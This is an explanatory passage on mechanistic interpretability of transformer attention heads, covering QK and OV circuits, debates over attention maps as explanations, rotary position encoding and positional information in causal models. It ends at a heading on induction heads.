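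They then compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. The cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a cosine of +0.17. The QK matrix therefore turns a mild similarity into a strong mismatch. The researchers call this *same-set suppression*.

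The foreign city gets the most attention mostly because the other cities' scores fall. If the four matching cities each scored −2 and the foreign one scored 0, the foreign city would get 65 per cent of the attention among the five. A list of feature pairs for the foreign city alone would not explain this, because the important terms are the negative ones for the other four cities.

The results were less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. In the QK attribution, the strongest pair of features was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, lowered it to 0.10. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27.

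To find out how "a" had acquired a Zambian feature, the researchers ranked the other heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only related token earlier in the passage. An earlier head read "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features to the stream at "a", and the later head's keys read those same features. This is an example of composition through the key, because the match depended on what the earlier head had written at "a" and not on the word itself.

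The swaps support same-set suppression but suggest it is only part of the explanation. It doesn't explain why Ivory Coast attracted so much more attention to "a" than a typical African country did. Luger and colleagues also found examples where the head attended between places in the same region, or where there were no places.

### Comparing a character count with a line width

A head can also compare quantities, not just match categories such as a colour and a fruit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) found this by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model receives tokens, not a page layout, so it has to count the characters since the last line break and compare that count with the length of earlier lines.

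The first clue came from QK attribution on one prompt, where the main query feature represented a current count of 35 to 50 characters and the main key feature, on an earlier newline token, represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. Several such features with overlapping ranges were often active at once. The researchers suspected that each feature covered a section of a continuous curve, and found that the residual stream represents the count as a twisting curve that lies mostly in six dimensions.

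They then trained linear classifiers for every count and every line width from 1 to 150 and compared their directions. In the residual stream, each count's direction was most similar to that of the equal line width, with a cosine of only about 0.25. After multiplication by the W_Q and W_K of one head, which they call a boundary head, the cosine rose to nearly 1, and the best match for a count was a slightly larger width. In a random head from the same layer, there was almost no pattern.

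In a simplified picture, count i and line width k sit on a circle at angles θi and θk, and the head's matrices rotate the counts forward by a fixed angle θε. The dot product is then cos(θ(k − i − ε)), which is highest when k − i = ε, meaning ε characters remain on the line. The same rotation works for every line width. If each number were a length along a single direction, the dot product would multiply the two lengths and grow steadily with the count, with no peak near the end of the line.

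The first boundary head that the researchers describe can't distinguish all the distances by itself, since it gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other boundary heads in the layer rotate the counts by different amounts, so each is most sensitive over a different range, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional space in which these outputs vary most, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. They could also change whether the model broke a line by replacing the estimate of the remaining characters.

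This is among the most complete explanations of a QK circuit in a large production model, but it required researchers to know the two quantities and label every token with them. Gurnee and colleagues expect the approach to be much harder to apply to concepts that nobody can describe with a number.

### Inhibition and priority

QK attribution scores every position and includes the negative terms, so it contains the information about why a head ignored a token. But Kamath and colleagues have to search by hand for the inhibitory effects that matter. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the last token competes for attention with 9,999 others, each with its own list of feature pairs. ACC++ accounts for this competition when it measures what caused a particular attention weight, but its result applies to one prompt and is not a general rule for which tokens suppress or outrank others.

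Competition for attention may also let a head prioritise some tokens over others. Suppose a head gives tokens of type A a score of 6, tokens of type B a score of 3 and everything else 0. In a text with one A, one B and ten other tokens, A gets 93 per cent of the attention and B gets 5. Without the A, B gets 67 per cent. The head in effect follows the rule "read A if there is one, otherwise B", even though B's score and feature pairs are the same in both texts. Luger and colleagues don't know how often trained heads work like this, because they have studied only one query token and one key token at a time.

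## What a head copies from the tokens it reads

The attention weights determine how much a head takes from each position. What it writes also depends on W_V and W_O, which always act one after the other. Multiplying them together gives a short formula for the head's output at position i:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV, with W_OV = W_V W_O

Each term in the head's output is an attention weight times the vector xⱼ at position j times W_OV. W_OV is the head's OV matrix and is the same for all positions. If the attention weights stay fixed, the output is linear in the vectors the head reads, so doubling xⱼ doubles its term. If xⱼ is the sum of an "animal" part and a "plural" part, the head writes the sum of what it would write for each part alone. W_OV may pass on "plural" and map "animal" to zero, so a head can attend to a word because it names an animal and copy only the fact that it is plural.

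The vector at the reading position affects only the attention weights in the formula. As Elhage and colleagues point out, two positions that attend equally to the same token therefore receive the same contribution from it.

### Copying and skip-trigrams

In a one-layer model without MLP layers, the vectors a head reads are token embeddings (leaving aside normalisation and position). Elhage and colleagues multiplied the embedding table, the OV matrix and the final matrix together to get a table with one entry for every pair of source token and output token. Each entry is the amount the head would add to the output token's logit if it gave the source token all its attention. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries. The QK matrix gives a second table of the same size, with the attention score for every pair of reading token and source token.

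Together, the two tables amount to a long list of rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, raise the logit of C". Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams. In one, A is "Israel", B is "K" and C is "nes", the next part of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

Most heads in these models devote much of their capacity to copying. Reading a token raises that token's own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens, while the QK matrix restricts the copying to places where the token could plausibly come next. Some heads copy words that the tokenizer has split. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises "alph". (In deeper models, copying heads also form the second half of the induction mechanism.)

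Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is scaled. Here an eigenvector is a weighted set of tokens, such as plural words with positive weights and singular words with negative ones. If its eigenvalue is positive, reading plural words raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular ones. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had eigenvalues positive enough to count as significant copying. The researchers also inspected the tables by hand, and their findings agreed with this count.

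Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but they don't prove that a head copies every token. Here is a made-up head with a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Token read | Change to the logit of A | Change to the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +4 |
| B | −2 | +5 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive, yet reading A makes A less likely. The eigenvalues sum to the same total as the diagonal entries (here −1 + 5 = 4), so the test measures copying on average across tokens. The definition of copying is also unclear. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms without repeating any token.

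Skip-trigrams also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" with a weight of 0.5, and its OV table adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when it reads "keep" with full attention. The head then adds 2 to both logits after either preposition, so it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". A lower attention weight from "at" would reduce both additions by the same factor. A single head can't favour "bay" after "at" and "mind" after "in", because the QK matrix pairs "keep" with the preposition, the OV matrix pairs "keep" with the output, and nothing in the head pairs the preposition with the output. Elhage and colleagues saw errors like this frequently. They think the model probably still benefits overall, and they expect other components to hide some of these errors in larger models,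 but they didn't measure how much the errors hurt performance.

### Heads that change what they carry

An OV matrix can also turn one token into a prediction of a different one. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". To adapt the OV table to full-sized models, they passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer before applying the OV matrix. A head passes their test on a token if it raises the score of the token's successor more than that of any other member of the same sequence. They call it a successor head if it passes for more than half the tokens in eight sets, which include numbers, months, days and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

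Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP layer's outputs in Pythia-1.4B and used it to find what the model's strongest successor head reads. For most numbers, the most important feature represented the last digit. The feature for 2 was present in "2", "32" and "172", and in "February", "second" and "twelve". When the researchers multiplied a digit's feature by the OV matrix and the final matrix, the result favoured numbers ending in the next digit.

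They then edited the head's input. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53 per cent of cases for months and 89 per cent for the numbers 20 to 29. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, and they failed for days and letters. The head has a general bias towards later items in a sequence. The digit features don't show this bias, so the head must also use other information.

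This head does more than count upwards. On 128 passages of ordinary text, examples of succession accounted for 38 per cent of the loss reduction that Gould and colleagues traced to the head. The head also helps complete acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" where the next token is "OSD".

Copy suppression reverses the effect of a copying head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that corrects earlier layers when they predict a repeated word too strongly. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends from "and" to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

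Both of the head's matrices fit this description. In the OV table, 85 per cent of the vocabulary's tokens are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it reads them. The researchers also used each token's output vector as the query, to imitate a confident prediction of that token. For 96 per cent of the vocabulary, the best-matching key came from the same token.

The researchers then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. For each token the head reads, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest of the head's output with averages. They measured the change in the model's output probabilities using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The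 change was 23.1 per cent as large as when they replaced the head's entire direct output with its average, so copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head wrote preserved 81.1 per cent of the effect, and restricting only which tokens it read from preserved 95.2 per cent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from other things the head writes. The researchers kept the model's own attention weights for the selected tokens, so the 95.2 per cent figure doesn't show that they can predict those weights. They don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

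Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair that makes ablations misleading. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the correct name in the "Alice and Bob" task, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, and two of them accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have heads that invert meanings. On the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", an earlier analysis by Anthropic had found that features for "small" led to features for "large", and the researchers suspected that "opposite heads" were responsible. Kamath and colleagues followed this up by calculating how much each head contributes to the link between a feature s at position j and a feature t at position i:

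fₛ(j) fₜ(i) aᵢⱼ (vₛ W_OV vₜᵀ)

The term in brackets measures the extent to which the head's OV matrix maps the direction of s to the direction of t. A limited group of heads carried the link from "small" to "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model produce synonyms of "petit". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

Both interventions changed where the heads attend, so they don't directly test the OV matrices. The evidence that those matrices turn "small" into "large" comes from the contributions calculated on a single prompt.

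### Attention maps as explanations

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether reading a token raises or lowers a prediction. A map of attention weights for "All's fair in love and" might show a strong line from "and" to "love". If that line belongs to the copy-suppression head, reading "love" makes the model less likely to say "love" next, though it would be easy to assume the opposite from the map.

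The dispute over such maps began with recurrent networks that had one attention layer on top. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two expectations: if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Neither held consistently. On tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering, the average rank correlation between a word's weight and the output's sensitivity to that word ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found a set of weights centred on "was" that gave almost the same output.

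The correlations were higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, when the model used a simple encoder that processed each word separately instead of a recurrent network. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes information from different words before attention reads it, so a position's vector no longer represents only its own word. The same mixing happens in the deeper layers of a transformer. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Explain't* that hidden vectors had lost much of their similarity to the original token embeddings by the middle layers. Attention maps still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the embeddings or added noise to the attention scores.

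Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that a researcher substitutes for one input at a time don't belong to any model that training could have produced. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Attention made little difference on some of the tasks. With equal weights on every word, the score on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

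"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether learned attention weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with alternative weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. On a medical dataset about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the learned ones. This suggests that the learned weights were far from arbitrary on some tasks, although a model could sometimes have used others.

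The formula for a head shows why different attention weights can often produce the same output. Suppose a head reads 100 tokens and its values have 64 dimensions. A change to the weights leaves the output the same if it satisfies 64 equations, one for each dimension. The weights must also still sum to one, which adds another equation. That leaves at least 35 independent ways to change the 100 weights without changing the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that this kind of ambiguity rules out explanations of the form "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different". Such an explanation might still work for differences large enough to change the output.

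Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) started from the premise that a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the size of the vector the head carries from it. The natural measure is the length of the whole term, aᵢⱼ‖xⱼW_OV‖. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, but the OV matrix turns their vectors into vectors of length 0.1 and 5, the terms have lengths of 0.08 and 1. The token with the smaller weight contributes over 12 times as much. This matters in practice because many heads give the first token a large weight but a very small value vector. However, the length doesn't show the direction of the effect or whether later layers use it.

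Experiments that intervene on heads have since shown that a large attention weight is poor evidence of a large effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work from 2019 in which Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time. Most contributed little, and the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues found that heads attending strongly to adjacent tokens were among the least important, while heads with lower weights that attended to rare words were essential.

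*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the model was most strongly inclined to use the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.011 if it went on to use the word and 0.012 if it avoided it. These figures are averages over all heads, so a few important heads could still have differed.

Other interventions support Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that learned attention matters. When Kamath and colleagues changed the features that determined where certain heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended, the model's answer about the colour of a banana changed. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the model.

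### The subspace that attention writes to

The heads of a standard attention layer have enough dimensions between them to fill the residual stream, but in practice their combined output uses a smaller part of it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with effective rank. They collected 10 million output vectors, subtracted the average, and calculated the singular values σₖ, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

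effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σₘ σₘ

With four equal singular values, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 70 per cent of the total and the others for 10 per cent each, the effective rank falls to about 2.6.

The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60 per cent of the stream's width, compared with about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and for the stream itself. This pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only the strongest 39.1 per cent of the attention output's directions, about 1,600 out of 4,096, recovered over 99 per cent of the performance lost by removing that output altogether. MLP outputs needed 95.3 per cent of their directions for the same recovery.

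Wang and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to the output matrix, which shrinks some directions far more than others. They also suggest that heads in the same layer write to overlapping subspaces. The finding applies to individual layers, so it doesn't show that attention as a whole leaves 40 per cent of the stream unchanged.

The active subspace matters when training sparse autoencoders. Their feature directions normally start spread at random over the whole space, and many of those outside the active subspace never become useful. In an autoencoder with a million features for Llama's attention outputs, 87 per cent of the features never activated. Starting the features inside the active subspace and changing the optimiser reduced this to less than 1 per cent.

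### Heads as gated channels

The singular vectors of a single head show which directions it writes to and what in the source token activates them. Just as Ω splits into pairs of query and key directions, the OV matrix splits into pairs of directions that the head reads and writes:

xⱼ W_OV = Σₖ ωₖ (xⱼ · pₖ) gₖ

When a token's vector has a component along the reading direction pₖ, the head writes along gₖ, with a strength that depends on the singular value ωₖ. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a head as a gated channel. Much information passes only if the two tokens match along a pair of QK directions and the source token also has a component along a reading direction of the OV matrix. The write directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the vector the head carries from token j has length √(Σₖ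 ωₖ²(xⱼ · pₖ)²) before the attention weight scales it. Kobayashi and colleagues' argument concerns this same length, which the formula splits by direction.

Cho and colleagues used this to study which words supply information to others. They measured how much each of 800 words changed a model's answers to 150 questions, then placed the words in 128 sentence templates to see how much their vectors varied with context. Words with a large effect on the answers, such as "Newton", had more stable vectors, while vaguer words such as "he" took in more from their surroundings. In Llama 3.2-1B, the more informative words also tended to extend further along the main key directions and OV reading directions. These correlations across words suggest that the weights bias heads towards copying from informative words.

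One head in that model attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". Its second pair of QK directions responds to festivals on the query side and to months, holidays and seasonal events on the key side. Its main OV reading directions respond to Christmas, Halloween and pumpkin spice. When the researchers set the singular value of that QK pair to zero, the attention between the two words weakened. This confirms that the pair helps determine where the head attends, but it doesn't test what the head writes at "pumpkin".

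A language model wrote the descriptions of these directions, and Cho and colleagues warn that such methods can also generate plausible descriptions of random directions. Many of the singular vectors they tested scored zero, perhaps because they represent something more abstract than the words that activate them. A singular vector can also mix several features, and one feature can span several vectors.

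## How token order enters attention

The attention formula doesn't depend on token order. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, each token's score depends only on the two vectors involved, and a sum is the same in any order. In the worked example from the first section, swapping the first two tokens also swaps their weights of 0.67 and 0.09, so the result is still (0.91, 0.33). MLP layers and normalisation don't add order information, because they process one position at a time. In a transformer with no causal mask and no position signal, the vector at "bites" would be the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" at every layer.

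The original Transformer solved this by adding a position vector to each token's embedding, made of sines and cosines of the position at different frequencies. GPT-3 instead learned one vector for each position during training. If tᵢ is the token's embedding and pᵢ its position vector, the score in the first layer (ignoring normalisation and the division by √d) expands into four terms:

(tᵢ + pᵢ) Ω (tⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = tᵢΩtⱼᵀ + tᵢΩpⱼᵀ + pᵢΩtⱼᵀ + pᵢΩpⱼᵀ

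The term tᵢΩtⱼᵀ compares the content of the two tokens, while pᵢΩpⱼᵀ depends only on their positions, so a head can use the second term to find the previous token whatever the words are. Another method, ALiBi, leaves the vectors unchanged and lowers each attention score by an amount that grows linearly with the distance between the tokens.

### Rotary encoding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary position encoding (RoPE), which models such as Llama 3 and Gemma use. RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. If the query is at position i, the key is at position j and the offset is Δ = i − j, the score is

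sᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σₙ |qᵢₙ| |kⱼₙ| cos(φₙ + gₙΔ), with gₙ = θ^(−2(n−1)/d)

Here |qᵢₙ| and |kⱼₙ| are the lengths of the nth arrows, φₙ is the angle from the key's arrow to the query's before rotation, and gₙ is the rotation speed in radians per token. The constant θ was originally 10,000, so speeds range from 1 radian per token to about 1/10,000. Both arrows turn at the same speed, so the tokens' positions affect the angle between them only through their offset. The tokens "Aunt Sally" can therefore match in the same way at positions 5 and 6 as at positions 905 and 906.

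Suppose the two arrows start aligned and have length 1. A pair that turns 1 radian per token contributes cos 1 = 0.54 at offset 1 and cos 3 = −0.99 at offset 3. A pair that turns 0.01 radians per token still contributes 0.54 at offset 100. The model can therefore use fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring positions and slow pairs to compare content almost regardless of distance.

Su and colleagues say that one advantage of RoPE is that the connection between tokens weakens with distance. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE works. The connection weakens when the query and key start out aligned, but when they start out misaligned, rotation can turn them towards each other. For random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. They also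 prove that for any nonzero query and any chosen distance, some key gives its highest score at that distance.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) partly supports the older view by showing that slow pairs can make attention decay with distance. The decay is much smaller than with an explicit distance penalty. Over several layers, the causal mask also counteracts it by increasing the influence of early tokens.

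### Fast pairs and previous-token heads

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. Induction heads use the information it supplies to copy repeated text. Barbero and colleagues show how to build a previous-token head with RoPE. Every token gets the same query, and every token's key is that query rotated forward by one step. The contribution of each pair of dimensions is then proportional to cos(gₙ(Δ − 1)), which is highest at Δ = 1, the previous token.

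One pair isn't enough to single out offset 1 in a long text. At offset 45, the fastest pair has turned almost exactly seven full circles since offset 1, so its contribution is nearly at its maximum again. The next pair in Gemma 7B, an open Google model, turns about 0.93 radians per token and contributes −0.99 times its maximum at offset 45. Adding pairs of different speeds leaves offset 1 as the only offset where every pair's contribution is at its maximum.

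To find out which speeds Gemma uses, Barbero and colleagues ran it on ten Shakespeare quotes and measured the average length of each pair's arrows in the queries and keys. A pair with short arrows can't affect the score much. Most of the length was in the slow pairs, though the first and last layers also made some use of fast pairs. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads relied heavily on fast pairs. One was a previous-token head, and the other made each token attend to itself. They don't know what the second head is for and suggest it might be a "training 'bug'".

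They then compared the heads with their construction. The score has an upper bound set by the lengths of the query and key, which it reaches when the two line up perfectly after rotation. In two heads where each token attends to itself, scores were roughly 70 to 90 per cent of this bound. The previous-token head matches the construction less closely, with scores for the previous token only 18 to 45 per cent of the bound on the seven tokens listed. Those scores still ranged from 13.7 to 35.3, compared with −1.5 to 5.2 for the token itself, so almost all the attention goes to the previous token.

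Llama 3.1 8B shows the same preference for slow pairs and has a head that uses fast pairs to make each token attend to itself. Seeing the same pattern in two model families is good evidence that it isn't peculiar to Gemma, but these measurements involve no intervention on the heads.

The contribution of each pair can be written as A cos(gₙΔ) + B sin(gₙΔ). The cosine part is the same for offsets of +1 and −1, so only the sine part can distinguish before from after. A previous-token head needs the sine part because, without it, the contribution of an aligned pair peaks at offset 0. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) removed the sine part from individual heads and found that its causal importance was concentrated and did not vary smoothly. In Pythia-410m, scores averaged over a body of text also peaked one token back for the strongest previous-token heads, as the construction predicts.

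### Slow pairs and content

Gemma also has a head that combines position and content. If the previous token is an apostrophe, as it is for the "m" in "I'm", the head attends to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the special token at the start of the text. Attention scores are about 7 for an apostrophe in the previous position, 2 for the opening token, and between 0 and −12 for everything else. The difference of 5 gives the apostrophe about 148 times as much attention as the opening token.

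The head detects the preceding apostrophe with fast pairs. A single slow pair, which turns about 0.0002 radians per token, raises the opening token's score relative to other tokens. It contributes about +24.9 for the opening token and −85.5 for an ordinary one, which become +1.6 and −5.3 after division by √256 = 16. These figures ignore rotation, but the pair makes only a quarter turn across Gemma's full context of about 8,000 tokens.

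Barbero and colleagues expect this mechanism to fail in much longer texts. With their published vectors, at a distance of 20,000 tokens, the same pair would contribute about −33 for the opening token and +141 for an ordinary one, reversing the preference. More generally, they prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't keep its attention on a chosen token wherever it appears in an arbitrarily long text. A larger θ slows the rotation, and Llama 3 sets it to 500,000.

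If slow pairs carry content, a model shouldn't need to rotate them at all. The researchers tested this by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on Wikipedia with different position encodings and comparing their perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Encoding | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Standard RoPE | 4.463 |
| No rotation in the slowest quarter of pairs | 4.441 |
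| No rotation in the fastest quarter of pairs | 4.459 |
| No rotation in the slowest three quarters | 4.530 |
| No position encoding | 4.859 |

The model clearly needs some rotation, but it doesn't need to rotate the slowest pairs. The evidence that removing their rotation helps is weaker, because the improvement is only 0.02 on Wikipedia and almost zero on a second dataset. The texts had at most 8,192 tokens, so the test can't show whether the change helps in very long contexts. How much a model uses fast and slow pairs may also depend on the training text. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) finds that the distances between related tokens in the training data shape which frequencies a model uses, so Gemma's greater use of slow pairs isn't due to RoPE alone.

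### Position from the mask alone

A causal mask gives a model information about position even without positional encoding. Suppose a head attends equally to every token the mask allows, and its value is 1 for the opening token and 0 for all others. Its output at position i is then 1/i, such as 0.25 at position 4 and 0.2 at position 5. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a first layer with a causal mask can recover absolute positions, given an opening token and suitable weights.

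Trained models do learn position this way. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 13.10 without position encoding, 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi. They also trained a model without a causal mask to fill in missing words. Its perplexity was 147 without position encoding and about 4 with it, which strongly suggests that the mask makes the difference. (Some recent large models omit position encoding from part or all of their layers.)

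Haviv and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to predict a token's position from its vector. In the model without position encoding, the probe's accuracy started at chance but rose above it within four layers. By the middle layers, it was about as accurate as in the model with learned position vectors. It was less accurate for tokens later in the text, which fits a count based on 1/i, since 1/1000 and 1/1001 are hard to tell apart. The researchers also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model uses word order to make its predictions.

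Even an untrained network contains some information about token positions. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that positions can be predicted from a randomly initialised, frozen model. Its explanation is that later positions average over more tokens, so the entries of their vectors vary less. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) propose a different signal in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, the similarity between vectors at nearby positions.

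Plain averages of unrelated vectors produce both signals. If every token's value has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, the average of the first k values has length 1/√k. The cosine between the averages at positions k and m, with k before m, is √(k/m). For positions 10 and 11 it is 0.95, and for positions 10 and 20 it is 0.71.

Zuo and colleagues found that training weakened both signals but usually damaged the lengths more. In one model trained to reverse digits, the lengths in the last layer ran in the opposite order. However, these were small models trained on short synthetic tasks, and later layers don't necessarily use a signal that the vectors contain.

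The mask can't fully replace RoPE. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single head with no position encoding can't implement the previous-token pattern. Suppose the opening token is followed by the same word twice. In the first layer, both copies have identical keys, so they get equal attention and neither can get more than half. Later layers can avoid this because the mask has already made the two copies' vectors different. Gemma's previous-token head is in the first layer, which would be impossible without RoPE or another position signal.

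The mask also makes attention weights depend on absolute position in models that use RoPE. Even if every score depended only on the offset between tokens, later tokens would have more positions to attend to, so attention also tends to spread out as texts get longer. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) separates the mask's effect from position information in the residual stream by removing the mask and measuring what remains. The method assumes that the two effects are additive.

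### Separate dimensions for content and position

Multi-head latent attention, introduced in the DeepSeek-V2 model, encodes position in a separate part of the query and key. For each token, the layer compresses the residual stream into a short vector shared by all heads, which supplies the values and the content part of the keys. The other part of the key comes directly from the stream, and the layer rotates only this part. The attention score is the sum of a content match and a rotary match. The compression saves memory because the model stores the short vector instead of every head's full keys and values.

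S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, studied whether a trained model uses this separation. Their model has 114 million parameters, with 48 content dimensions and 16 rotary dimensions per head, and they analysed it after fine-tuning on simple stories. In layer 12, a linear probe classified whether a token was a character in the story with 95.5 per cent accuracy from both the compressed vector and the full stream. Accuracy in placing a token in one of 16 sections of the text was 21.7 per cent from the compressed vector and 37.2 per cent from the stream.

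The probe scored 21.7 per cent, about three and a half times the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. S and colleagues call this near chance and conclude that the compressed vector discards position, but the result shows only that the vector holds less accessible position information. A nonlinear probe might have found more. The result is also correlational, since a probe tests what information a vector contains, not whether the model uses it.

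The study's other main test is correlational too, as its authors acknowledge. They added noise to early tokens and measured how much the compressed vector changed in each layer, giving more weight to examples where the correct next token became less likely. Layer 15 scored highest. They never put the original vectors back to see whether the prediction recovered, so the score doesn't show that this layer caused the errors. They also trained only one model and didn't compare it with a matching standard model.

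The design also doesn't guarantee that content and position stay separate, because the rotary part of the key is calculated from the full residual stream and can carry both. Switching off the rotary part and measuring which heads stop working would be a more direct test of how the model splits content and position between the rotary part and the rest of the key.

### What position does to feature-based explanations

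QK attribution explains an attention score with one fixed weight for each pair of features. With RoPE, that weight depends on the offset, because the matrix Ω becomes

Ω_Δ = W_Q R_Δ W_Kᵀ

where R_Δ rotates each pair by its speed times the offset. For example, suppose the yellow–banana weight of 0.5 from the earlier example comes entirely from one aligned pair that turns 0.1 radians per token. The weight would be 0.44 at an offset of 5 and −0.49 at an offset of 30. The same two features would then attract attention at one distance and repel it at another. The singular vectors of a head's Ω also describe it only at offset zero.

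RoPE also changes the bias terms. The term that pairs the query-side bias with the key-side bias now varies with distance, so it no longer cancels in the softmax and can produce a previous-token head by itself. An explanation that listed only pairs of features would miss the main reason such a head attends to the previous token.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encoding adds positional information that isn't in the residual stream. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they studied heads that carry "Aunt" forward to the first "Sally". Content features explained most of the attention scores, as a "first name" feature on the query side matched a "title preceding a name" feature on the key side. Barbero and colleagues describe Gemma's previous-token head as attending regardless of meaning. These findings concern different models and can both hold, since a score can include a positional part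 and a content part. The two parts can't be separated on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, because "Aunt" is both the token just before "Sally" and the only title before it. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter when a text contains several titled names, but they left this for future work.

Researchers don't have a general rule for how heads weigh position against content. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that the effect of distance under RoPE depends on the lengths and starting angles of the arrows, which differ from token to token. The paper isolates position by comparing two tokens with identical keys, but it presents this as an approximation, not a description of trained models in general. Barbero and colleagues also caution that they may have missed a role for pairs of intermediate speed, which have short but nonzero arrows in Gemma.

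## Induction: two heads that continue a repeated pattern

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and raises the logit of "Sally". A head in the first layer can't do this, because its key at "Sally" depends only on that token and its position, and neither shows that "Aunt" came just before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information. Induction is the best-known example of composition, in which a later head uses what an earlier head wrote.

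### Query, key and value composition

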